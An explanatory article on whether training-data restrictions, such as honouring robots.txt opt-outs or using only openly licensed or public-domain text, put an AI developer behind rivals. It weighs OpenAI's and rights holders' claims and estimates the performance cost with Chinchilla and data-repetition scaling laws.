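# Ethical limits on AI training data and whether they put a developer behind

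## Data restrictions and the claim that they slow a developer down

Large language models learn to write by predicting the next fragment of text in enormous collections of existing writing, much of it by people who never agreed to the use. Some AI developers therefore limit what they train on. They may skip websites that ask AI crawlers to stay away, use only text that is openly licensed or paid for, or exclude their users' conversations. OpenAI and other large companies argue that if the law imposed such limits, rivals who ignored them would take the lead. Some researchers, and organisations that represent authors and publishers, disagree. The dispute has legal and moral sides, but it also depends on the empirical question of how much worse a model gets when text is left out of its training data, and whether anything else can make up for the loss.

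### How text becomes a model

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words that average about four bytes each in English. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes a corpus, a collection of text or other training material. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. After trillions of these steps, the model has learned the structure of the language and many facts about the world, as Kandpal, Lester and colleagues explain in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025).

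A pretrained model only continues the text it receives. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant or agent by training it further on instructions, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks. Most disputes over ownership concern pretraining, which uses far more text. Refusing to use customers' conversations mainly affects post-training.

Developers measure the size of a training run in compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10²² operations. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Willison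 (2026). Its training took about 260 times as much compute, counting only the active parameters. This gap matters because the argument about falling behind concerns runs as large as Inkling's, and many experiments on restricted data are closer in size to the smaller run.

OpenAI's *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) to a House of Lords committee lists three sources of training data for the company's models: publicly available material on the internet, material licensed from third parties, and information from users and human trainers. For web text, many developers start with Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of copied web pages, and filter it. They add books, program code from sites such as GitHub, forums such as Stack Exchange, research papers and encyclopedias. They also buy access to archives, and OpenAI had a deal with the Associated Press by the end of 2023.

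Copyright covers nearly all of this text, since it typically applies to any original work that someone has written down, with or without a notice. Some text is still free to reuse. Books published in the United States before 1929 are out of copyright, and text by federal employees was never under it. Stack Exchange posts are copyrighted, but their licence lets anyone reuse them. Kandpal and colleagues count text as openly licensed only if its owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, which excludes the common licences that forbid commercial use. Text can therefore be copyrighted without being unlicensed, and some of the best-known statements in the dispute blur this distinction.

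### What falling behind means

Competitive lag is how far a developer trails its rivals. It can be measured as the difference in performance at equal compute, the extra compute the developer would need to catch up, or the delay in months. In an invented example, a developer excludes part of the web from its training data, and its next model answers 70 per cent of a test's questions correctly, while a rival's model built with the same compute answers 72 per cent. The lag is two percentage points. If the developer would need 20 per cent more compute to reach 72 per cent, the lag is also 20 per cent of a training budget. If the compute it can afford doubles every six months, it will wait about seven weeks for that extra compute.

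Extra compute does not always make up for missing data. If a fact appears only in text outside the training data, the model cannot learn it, however much compute the developer uses, until the developer finds another source for it.

All three measures are relative, which people on both sides tend to forget. A rule that binds every developer may make every model worse, but it puts no developer behind the others if it burdens them all equally. The European Union's AI Act comes close to such a rule within one market. *AI And Copyright* (Schröder, 2025) explains that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs, the signals rights holders use to exclude their work from AI training. A company that honours opt-outs where no law requires it may fall behind, because its rivals can still collect the work it leaves out.

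A developer that puts safety first loses influence as well as sales when it falls behind. The companies with the most capable systems decide how to build those systems and which precautions to include. A company that trails them has less influence on those decisions, however careful its own practice. Such a developer would have a serious reason to reconsider a data rule that delayed it by a year, but it could more easily accept a delay of a few weeks.

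### The argument, link by link

The claim that restrictions slow a developer down is a chain of four propositions, and it holds only if all four do.

1. *The rule removes data.* This sounds trivial, but a rule can remove much less than its wording suggests. The Copyright Alliance (2025), an American lobby for rights holders, complains that works stay in AI corpora after their owners opt out, because copies survive on licensees' sites, on other platforms and on pirate sites. Testing the proposition means writing the rule down exactly and counting the tokens it takes away.

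2. *The removed data matters.* A billion tokens of duplicated shop listings and a billion tokens of medical research count the same in a tally and do very different things for a model. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of data, gives a first estimate of the loss. The cleaner test is to train the same model twice, with the text and without it. Models built entirely under a restriction then show whether the result survives at larger scale and outside text.

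3. *Nothing can replace it at bearable cost.* Candidates include licences, newly digitised books and text written by other models. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub told the US Copyright Office that obtaining consent at the necessary scale is "not feasible", even where the owner of a work is known, in a passage that The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement* (2024) quotes in order to dispute it. The reply there is that collective licensing exists for exactly this situation, in which one user needs permission from very many owners. Only prices can settle the matter.

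4. *Rivals keep using it.* Here the evidence lies in what courts and legislatures let competitors do, what settlements cost them, and how their released models compare with those of restrained developers.

### Who makes the claim

OpenAI has made this claim to governments twice, in different forms. In evidence to the House of Lords, dated 5 December 2023 and made public in January 2024, it wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", a line newspapers and campaigners have repeated since. Taken literally, this is close to a truism, since copyright covers almost everything, including openly licensed text. The only alternative OpenAI describes is training on public domain books and drawings more than a century old, which hardly anyone proposes requiring. The statement leaves open how well a model would perform if trained on openly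 licensed modern text, or on a web corpus that excludes sites that object.

The second version is explicitly about a race. In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) told the White House science office that if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data while American companies lose fair use, the doctrine in US law that permits some copying without consent, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument at least has the right form, because it compares a restrained party with an unrestrained one, but OpenAI's section on copyright contains no estimate of the loss in performance, compute or months.

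The prediction is harder to accept as it stands because OpenAI also says, in the same submission, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that holds for data, losing a tenth of the supply would lower intelligence by less than a sixth of what doubling the supply would add. A ban on all unlicensed text would remove far more than a tenth, and some text is worth more than its share of the supply. But the principle does not support the idea that even a small restriction is fatal.

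OpenAI's view of opt-outs has also shifted in emphasis. It told the Lords that it had led the industry in letting websites block its crawler. Fifteen months later it listed the EU's opt-out regime among the things that favour China, arguing that the regime reduces the supply of training data. The two positions are compatible, since a company can offer an opt-out voluntarily and still oppose a legal duty to do so. OpenAI has an interest in the matter because it trains on such material and is a defendant in lawsuits over it.

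The US government now takes OpenAI's side in the largest of those suits. The Justice Department's court statement of 1 September 2026, reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), is more careful than OpenAI's submission. The department takes no position on whether licensing is feasible or threatens the industry's existence. It says only that compulsory payment would hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. It adds that only the largest companies might be able to afford the fees, in which case even a rule that bound every American developer would set the smaller ones back. The administration has a stake in the matter because its declared policy is American dominance in AI. The statement is advisory, and Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in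 New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reports that it appears to be the government's first intervention in the cases over AI training.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, compares the EU's present opt-out system with an opt-in system, under which developers would need a licence before using data. In its central scenario, the opt-out system preserves €942 billion of potential additional GDP by 2035 that the opt-in system would forfeit. Having no restrictions would deliver €1.2 trillion, €258 billion more than the opt-out system. The brief also warns that strict rules would drive firms to more permissive countries. These estimates are for an entire economy, so working out how far a particular developer would fall behind requires further assumptions about how much worse its models would be.

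*The TDM equation* (Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen, 2026) gives a score of 0.51 on a complex-reasoning benchmark for a model trained with text and data mining and 0.25 for one trained without it. Text and data mining is the EU's legal term for automated analysis of texts, including AI training. Google and the technology trade group CCIA Europe commissioned the study. Halving a score would be a severe penalty, but the gap measures the effect of data only if the two models match in size, number of tokens and training method. Developers who accept restrictions often also have less money, which lowers scores on its own.

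Both studies defend the opt-out and criticise compulsory licensing, so citing them against honouring opt-outs misrepresents their position.

### Who denies it

Kandpal and colleagues offer the most substantial denial of this claim. They assembled the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, and trained two models on it. They report performance comparable to that of models with about the same number of parameters and training tokens, such as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI, the research group that led the release, calls the common idea that unlicensed text drives performance "unjustified".

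EleutherAI acknowledges in the same post that models trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered corpus of unlicensed web pages, still did better overall in the group's small-scale tests. It attributes this to FineWeb's far larger starting pool, which let its makers be more selective. That explanation is plausible, but it supports much of the case that restrictions slow a developer down, because restrictions shrink the pool. The evidence is also limited by the scale of the two models, which were trained on 1 and 2 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the team's own reference point for current practice, was trained on 36 trillion and beat them on most tests. The team also has an interest in the result. Many of its members build open datasets for a living, EleutherAI describes openness as one of its deep values, and the funders include the Mozilla Foundation, which has worked with EleutherAI on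 open data.

Fairly Trained, which certifies AI models whose makers had permission for their data, makes the more modest claim that there is "no fundamental reason" why developers of language models cannot respect creators' rights. It wrote this in *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*, after certifying its first language model, KL3M from 273 Ventures, in March 2024. KL3M supports the claim but does not show that such a model can compete, and its corpus consists almost entirely of government documents. Fairly Trained's founder said in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright* that people kept asking where the companies that train on licensed work were, and that certification was the quickest way to show them. Fairly Trained charges $500 to $6,000 a year for a certificate, according to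 its *Licensed Model Certification*, and its supporters include the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which received OpenAI's evidence in an earlier inquiry, was not persuaded that copyright law is the problem. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) attributes the threat to creators to widespread unlicensed use of their work and finds no need to reform Britain's copyright framework.

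The Copyright Alliance goes furthest, telling the White House science office in October 2025 that "Copyright is not a barrier" to developing generative AI. It represents more than 2 million creators and 15,000 organisations, many of which sell licences or hope to. It argues that licences are a cost of doing business, like chips and cloud services, and cites deals with the Associated Press, Condé Nast, News Corp and others as proof that the market works. The comparison with chips is a fair answer to anyone who calls licensing impossible, but a weaker one on competitive lag, because rivals also have to buy chips, while a rival who scrapes text pays nothing for it unless a court makes it pay. Many copyright owners are seeking such rulings. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026), the Alliance's chief executive, counts over 100 copyright suits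 against AI companies.

The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for rights holders, opposes opt-outs as strongly as OpenAI does, but for the opposite reason. It wants developers to ask permission first, and regards a system that lets them use any work whose owner hasn't opted out as a barrier to licensing. It therefore rejects as too weak the compromise that Biga defends with funding from Meta.

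## Choosing a rule and counting the text it removes

A developer that asks every author for permission gives up far more text than one that only skips websites that object. Most proposals for published text amount to one of six rules, listed here from loosest to strictest.

| Rule | What the developer may use | Whose consent it secures |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt at crawl time | Pages whose site did not block the crawler on the day it visited | The site operator's, on that day; silence counts as consent |
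| Retroactive robots.txt | The same pages, minus those of sites that have since blocked AI crawlers | The site operator's, on a later date; silence still counts |
| Terms of service | Pages of sites whose written terms do not forbid crawling or AI use | The site operator's, including wishes that robots.txt cannot express |
| Licensed data only | Text whose owner has agreed to supply it | The owner's, for this use, usually for payment |
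| Openly licensed text | Text whose owner lets anyone use it for any purpose, plus the public domain | The owner's, given to everybody in advance |
| Public domain only | Text that copyright no longer covers or never did | Nobody's, because the law requires none |

Both robots.txt rules depend on a file in which a website's operator lists what automated crawlers may not collect. The operator can address all crawlers at once or name individual ones, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. The file has no legal force of its own, though every major search engine respects it, according to *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues of the websites behind three AI training corpora.

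Both robots.txt rules treat a site operator who has never heard of AI crawlers as having agreed to them. Longpre and colleagues decline to make that assumption. The operator also often didn't write the text on the site. A newspaper usually owns the articles it publishes online, but forum posts belong to the people who wrote them, and those people have no say over the forum's robots.txt file.

Terms of service are written in ordinary prose, so they can express more, such as allowing search engines but not AI training, or research but not commercial use. However, crawlers cannot easily parse them, and most ignore them.

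An agreement with the owner gives the clearest consent, because the owner knows what the text is for. How much text remains under a rule requiring such an agreement depends on the deals a particular developer can sign, so there is no general figure. Consent is less clear with an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues, who built the Common Pile from openly licensed text, concede that an owner who chose such a licence may never have thought of AI training. They respond that most open licences grant the rights "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised".

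Some text passes one of the six rules but fails a looser one. For example, a publisher may block every crawler but sell the same articles under licence.

### Removing text from sites that have since opted out

Common Crawl, the archive that most web corpora come from, obeys robots.txt on the day its crawler visits. If it copied a page in 2016 and the site's operator blocked AI crawlers in 2023, the copy stays in the archive. A developer that trains on the archive therefore satisfies the crawl-time rule without doing anything, even though it uses text from many operators who now object, which retroactive filtering would remove.

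The largest published example comes from Apertus, a pair of language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2026). The team took the million English sites that contribute the most text to FineWeb and the million non-English sites that contribute the most to its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. For every site still online, the team fetched the robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025 and checked whether it blocked AI crawlers.

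The team's list contains the crawlers of eleven organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, ByteDance, Huawei and Common Crawl, as well as the wildcard that addresses all crawlers. If a site blocked any entry on the list, the team deleted that site's text from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. It kept text from sites that had no robots.txt file and sites that had gone offline.

FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, shrank from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion, or about 8 per cent. FineWeb-2 shrank from 47 trillion to 45 trillion, about 4 per cent, mostly in widely used European languages. The loss also varies by subject. The filter removed about 10 per cent of the documents in DCLM-Edu, another selection of educational English pages, and 13.5 per cent of those in MegaMath-Web, a corpus of mathematical pages.

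These percentages measure how much more text is removed by the retroactive rule than by the crawl-time rule. They leave out every page that Common Crawl never copied because the site was already blocking it, and nobody can count those pages from the corpus. A rival that ignored robots.txt would have more than the original 4.9 trillion tokens to choose from.

The team raised the count by deleting any site that blocked even one company, which is strict, particularly when that company isn't the one training the model. But the count also leaves out some text, because the team did not check sites outside the top two million, closed sites can no longer block anyone, and copies of blocked articles remain on other websites.

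Ordinary cleaning removes as much text as the opt-outs do, or more. To reduce toxic language, the same team used a classifier to discard the worst-scoring 5 per cent of documents in each of nine languages. In FineWeb-2, selecting for quality removed roughly 74 per cent of documents, about fifteen times as many as the opt-outs did. The opt-outs could still do harm, because a quality filter is designed to remove the worst text, while a website's decision to block crawlers is unrelated to the quality of its pages.

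*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) examines what the filter removes from FineWeb-Edu. The sites that lost the most documents publish mainly news, science and technology, or health information. Among the top fifty, ten news sites, including the BBC, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, account for about 1 billion removed tokens. Nine medical sites, such as WebMD and Healthline, account for about 10 billion, although newspapers have led the public argument over AI training.

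The mix of topics barely changed, though news and science lost a little of their share and personal blogs gained. Fan and colleagues also simulated a much wider refusal by removing 1,158 news publishers from the remaining text, which cut another 4 per cent of the tokens.

### Why the 2024 audit gives different figures

Longpre and colleagues reported three different measures of restriction that people often quote interchangeably. They found that by April 2024, about 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a widely used English web corpus, came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI crawler. Among the largest and most actively maintained sites in C4, the figure was 28 per cent. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of the corpus.

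The 5 per cent and 28 per cent figures are compatible because they describe different sets of websites. The 28 per cent covers only the 2,000 sites that contribute the most text to C4, out of nearly 16 million. If those sites supplied a tenth of the corpus (an invented share), blocking 28 per cent of their text would remove 2.8 per cent of the whole. Large sites block far more often than small ones. Half of the 2,000 largest sites across the audit's three corpora publish news, while most of the rest of the web consists of personal sites, organisations' sites, shops and blogs.

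Several differences separate the 5 per cent from Apertus's 8 per cent:

- **Date.** The audit stops in April 2024, nine months before the Apertus team fetched its files. Blocking was rising quickly, from about 1 per cent of tokens in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent across the audit's three corpora.
- **Corpus.** C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019. FineWeb-Edu draws on crawls from 2013 to 2024 and keeps educational pages.
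- **Method.** The audit examined about 14,000 sites and estimated the rest, with a margin of 1.5 percentage points either way for C4. The Apertus team looked up two million sites.
- **Missing files.** The audit excluded sites whose history it could not retrieve. The Apertus team counted them as willing, which lowers its percentage.
- **Crawlers.** The audit followed five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The Apertus list is longer but omits the Internet Archive.

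Longpre and colleagues also forecast that by April 2025 sites would fully block a further 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens in each corpus, which would have put C4 at 7 to 9 per cent. The 8 per cent that the two Swiss teams found in January 2025 fits this forecast, but it is only weak confirmation because the corpora differ. Even the Apertus paper, which appeared in July 2026, relies on files from January 2025. A developer that adopts the rule now has to fetch the files again, and the loss has probably changed since then.

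The 45 per cent figure is much less certain. The audit's sample puts restrictive terms at 43 per cent of C4, but the true share could be anywhere from 28 to 58 per cent, and an automatic system, not a lawyer, classified the terms. Even 28 per cent is several times what robots.txt removes. Among the largest sites in C4, 35 per cent of the tokens come from sites whose terms forbid crawling but whose robots.txt does not restrict it. For a developer choosing among the looser rules, honouring terms of service would remove far more text than applying robots.txt retroactively.

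Robots.txt can also be stricter than a site's terms. Some operators prohibit only commercial use in their terms but block crawlers in general, because robots.txt lets them name a crawler but not a purpose. A developer that obeys the file may then leave out text that the operator would have let a university use. Longpre and colleagues argue for a new standard that would let operators specify the uses they object to, such as AI training, without listing every company that might do it.

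### Whose blocks a developer counts

"We respect robots.txt" can mean that a company obeys only the lines addressed to its own crawler. Under that reading the same promise costs some companies much more than others. Hernández-Cano and colleagues break down about 2.2 million English documents that their filter removed, according to which crawlers the sites had blocked:

| Crawler | Share of the removed documents whose sites block it |
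|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 82% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 64% |
| Google-Extended (Google) | 52% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 44% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent (Meta) | 18% |
| PanguBot (Huawei) | 2% |

If this breakdown is typical of the full 8 per cent, OpenAI would lose about 6.5 per cent of FineWeb-Edu by honouring the blocks on its own crawler, Meta about 1.5 per cent, and Huawei about 0.2 per cent. The audit shows the same pattern among C4's largest sites, where operators had blocked OpenAI from 25.9 per cent of the tokens and Meta from 4.1 per cent.

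Longpre and colleagues think it more likely that many operators don't know of the less famous crawlers, or can't keep their block lists up to date, than that they trust Meta or Huawei more. The researchers found that 4.5 per cent of sites had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic says it does not use, but not its real crawler. Counting a block on one AI company as a block on all of them, as the Apertus team did, probably comes closer to what most operators want, but it means giving up text that competitors can take without breaking their own promises.

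### Counting openly licensed and public domain text

Under a strict rule, the remaining text is easier to count than the text removed. The Common Pile holds 7,558 GB of text as collected and 1,838 GB after filtering. At four bytes per token, the filtered text comes to about 460 billion distinct tokens.

Everything in the larger figure had already passed the licence test, so licensing does not explain this drop. Nearly four-fifths of the reduction is program code, which fell from 4,775 GB to 260 GB. Kandpal and colleagues kept code in only 15 languages, and only if a classifier rated it as educational and well documented. A developer with a laxer standard could keep more code under the same licence rule. Most of the remaining reduction comes from patents, web pages and volunteers' archives of small wikis.

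The Common Pile has about a tenth as much text as the 4.5 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu that remain after retroactive filtering, and it includes code and patents, which FineWeb-Edu wasn't built to collect. This comparison is fairer than one with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus or the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3, which are about 30 to 80 times the size of the Common Pile. Those totals exaggerate the shortage because they count how many tokens the model processed, and the Apertus team used some of its datasets in several stages of training. Developers restricted to a small corpus can repeat it too, as the Common Pile's makers did.

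Allowing only openly licensed text removes nearly all the text on ordinary web pages. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots, about half of those in existence, for pages with an open Creative Commons licence. After checking and filtering, they had 58 GB, or roughly 15 billion tokens. That is about a third of 1 per cent of the filtered FineWeb-Edu, which is only a selection from the English web. The search missed some open text because it kept only sites the team had checked by hand. However, the team expected only a modest gain from searching the remaining snapshots, because the snapshots overlapped so much.

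A rule that admits only the public domain roughly halves the Common Pile again. The sources that Kandpal and colleagues describe as public domain, or as the work of US federal agencies, total about 920 GB after filtering, or 230 billion tokens. American patents make up 72 per cent of that, and court decisions, government documents and old books make up most of the rest. The four book collections come to 137 GB, about 34 billion tokens, and are the nearest match to the century-old books in OpenAI's evidence to the House of Lords. Openly licensed text as a whole is more than thirteen times as large as these collections.

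The supply of open text is also growing. About half of the Common Pile, some 3.8 TB before filtering, dates from 2020 or later.

### Stack Exchange, where two rules disagree

Text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on programming, mathematics and other subjects, passes one of the strictest rules but fails one of the looser ones. The posts carry a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone reuse them if they credit the author and release any adaptation on the same terms. Kandpal and colleagues therefore included the posts, which come to 90 GB after filtering, or about 22 billion tokens, and used them heavily in training. Fan and colleagues' filter removes documents from stackexchange.com because its operator blocks at least one AI crawler, and the site is among the fifty that lost the most documents.

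The case for keeping the posts is that the people who wrote them agreed to a licence that lets others reuse them. The company that runs the site controls robots.txt, but it did not write the posts. If consent means the author's consent, the licence is better evidence of it than robots.txt.

The case against is that the licence has conditions a language model may not be able to meet. Someone who republishes a dataset can easily credit the authors, but working out which posts influenced a model's answer is still a research problem, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody who answered a programming question in 2012 was also almost certainly not thinking of a commercial chatbot. The licence shows that the author agreed to reuse in general, and a developer has to decide whether that is enough.

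Developers have chosen different rules. KL3M's developers reject text under CC BY-SA, a share-alike licence, which is why their corpus consists almost entirely of government documents. For post-training, the Apertus team also excluded share-alike datasets, along with datasets from sites that block AI crawlers, and it gives Stack Exchange as an example. But it used Wikipedia, which is under CC BY-SA, in pretraining. A single model can thus follow one rule for its web text and another for its instructions, so anyone comparing "compliant" models has to check each stage separately.

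A developer that wanted to satisfy both the licence rule and the opt-out rule would leave out Stack Exchange, which makes up about 5 per cent of the filtered Common Pile. Newer posts might soon be hard to get anyway, because an open licence does not oblige anyone to supply the text. Stack Exchange stopped uploading regular copies of its posts to the Internet Archive in July 2024. Logged-in users can still download each site's posts, but those files lack many questions, and closed sites are no longer available. Kandpal and colleagues had to combine the last official release with a copy that volunteers uploaded in December 2024.

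### False labels and licences that cover only the collection

A count of openly licensed text is only as accurate as the licence labels it relies on. People often repost copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant, a practice known as license laundering. Somebody might upload a television programme to YouTube and mark it as free to reuse, and a filter that reads only the label would accept it.

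Kandpal and colleagues responded by leaving out whole sources whose labels they did not trust. These included OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers, and YouTube Commons, a collection of transcripts. For YouTube, they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material, which yielded 1.1 million videos. They also dropped wikis that seemed to consist of song lyrics or transcripts.

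The team also had to check web pages, because a search for Creative Commons markers also finds pages where the licence covers only one photograph and the article around it is fully protected by copyright. They inspected the 1,000 sites that supplied the most text and could confirm for only 537 of them that the licence covered everything on the site. A developer that trusted the markers would have collected far more text but wrongly believed that all of it was openly licensed.

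Automatic checks also miss text that is openly licensed. Many sites show their licence as an image, which text-processing software tends to miss. Others show contradictory terms, with "All rights reserved" next to a Creative Commons label. The web probably contains more openly licensed text than anyone has been able to verify, and a token count alone does not show how much is lost in checking.

Licences on whole datasets also cause confusion, because they may not cover the documents inside. FineWeb and Dolma, two of the best-known web corpora, are available under a licence called ODC-By. Kandpal and colleagues explain that it covers the collection but not the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright. The Apertus paper describes its web data, which comes largely from FineWeb, as permissive content, although the team did not obtain licences from the sites that remained after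 it removed those that had objected.

Licences can also conflict within a dataset, especially one assembled from other datasets. The Apertus team compared the licence on each compound post-training dataset with the licences of its parts, and dropped the few where somebody had relabelled restricted material. Even careful work leaves some errors. The Common Pile warns that a government document may quote a copyrighted book, and that owners may have changed their licences since the text was collected in late 2024.

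### Who else follows these rules

Many developers say they respect opt-outs. Apple, for example, honours blocks on its own crawler when it gathers training data, according to Fan and colleagues. DeepMind used licences to decide which code files to leave out of the training data for AlphaCode, its 2022 programming system.

Outsiders cannot easily check such promises. Longpre and colleagues report that publishers have accused several AI companies of ignoring robots.txt, but could not confirm what had happened in each case. The companies may have been fetching pages to answer users' questions, not to train a model. OpenAI uses a separate crawler for that purpose, and blocking only GPTBot does not block it. A site's records can show that a crawler visited a forbidden page, but not whether the page became training data. They also don't show what a company took from an old Common Crawl snapshot,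 because the company can use the snapshot without visiting the site.

The EU's legal duty to respect opt-outs comes from Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Act's preamble extends this to any provider that offers its model in the EU, wherever it did the training, so that nobody gains an advantage from laxer copyright rules elsewhere. The duty took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce it with fines from August 2026.

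The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other common machine-readable opt-outs. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

The code's promise about robots.txt applies when a crawler visits a site, which is the loosest rule in the table above. Hernández-Cano and colleagues designed their filters with the Act in mind, but they went further by deleting text from crawls up to twelve years old. If rivals in Europe only follow robots.txt as they crawl, a developer that copies Apertus loses about 8 per cent of its English web text, which those rivals can keep.

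## Estimating the loss in performance from missing text

Honouring retroactive opt-outs removes about 8 per cent of an educational English web corpus, while training only on the Common Pile leaves a developer with about 460 billion tokens. A developer can estimate how either restriction would affect a model before training it, because a model's error falls predictably as the model and its training data grow.

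Researchers measure this error as loss. They give the model text it has not seen, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 1.93 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14.5 per cent.

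### The scaling law and its constants

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted one formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict the next word with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built to test its conclusions.

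The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The published constants looked suspicious partly because they implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants give about 20. The original team later confirmed that the error arose because its fitting software had stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded the exponent on data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which distorts the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical corpus of that time.

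The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. With these figures, the penalty for size is 0.081 and the penalty for data is 0.032, and adding E gives a loss of 1.93. Doubling the tokens would cut the data penalty by 22 per cent, or 0.007. A data rule changes only the data penalty, B/D^β, so the effect of removing text is the difference in this term with and without that text.

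### What repeated text is worth

The Chinchilla law applies when a model is trained on each token only once. A developer with little text can train on it several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much the extra passes help by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on samples of C4.

Their reasoning is that a model has already learned part of what a text contains, so each further pass teaches it a fixed fraction less than the pass before. Adding up the shrinking contributions gives, to a close approximation:

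effective data = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The effective data replaces D in the scaling law. The team's experiments put R* at 15.39, so each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the last. Four passes (R = 3) are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7U fresh tokens. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6U, and the total cannot exceed 16.4U however many passes are made.

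A direct test supports the claim that training on the same text a few times does little harm to performance. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion distinct tokens, and another of the same size on four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was 0.5 per cent higher.

### Three worked cases

If opt-outs remove 8 per cent of a developer's 15 trillion tokens, it trains on 13.8 trillion. The data penalty rises by 0.001, from 0.0316 to 0.0326. Most of this increase comes from the shorter training run, which also costs 8 per cent less. If the developer spends the saving on repeating some of the remaining text, the difference falls to about three millionths under the repetition formula. By this measure, the quantity of text that opt-outs remove hardly matters, and any serious loss in performance would have to come from the content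 of the missing text.

Training once on 460 billion tokens of openly licensed text gives a data penalty of 0.113. The penalty for Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens is 0.023, so the gap is 0.090.

**Openly licensed text, repeated.** The same 460 billion tokens do much better with repetition:

| Passes over 460 billion tokens | Worth in fresh tokens | Gap to 36 trillion fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 trillion | 0.090 |
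| 4 | 1.7 trillion | 0.047 |
| 16 | 4.9 trillion | 0.025 |
| 78 | 7.5 trillion | 0.018 |

Seventy-eight passes bring the total to 36 trillion tokens, matching the rival model's amount of training if both models are the same size. About half the gap disappears by the fourth pass, and passes beyond the seventy-eighth would add almost nothing.

The table leaves out a further penalty for very large models. Muennighoff and colleagues found that when a model is too big for its distinct text, extra parameters also lose value, and do so faster than repeated tokens. By their formula, 460 billion distinct tokens suit a model with about 23 billion parameters, and a larger model trained on them can never be worth more than one with about 150 billion parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, this penalty raises the gap from 0.018 to nearly 0.05. The 0.018 figure therefore applies to models the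 size of Qwen3 8B, and a developer at the frontier should expect a larger gap.

### Converting loss into compute

A loss gap of 0.090 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability about 9 per cent lower than its rival does. A gap of 0.018 means 1.8 per cent lower, and a gap of 0.001 means 0.1 per cent lower. Differences that look this small can still matter, because the improvement a developer gets from a great deal of extra compute also looks tiny.

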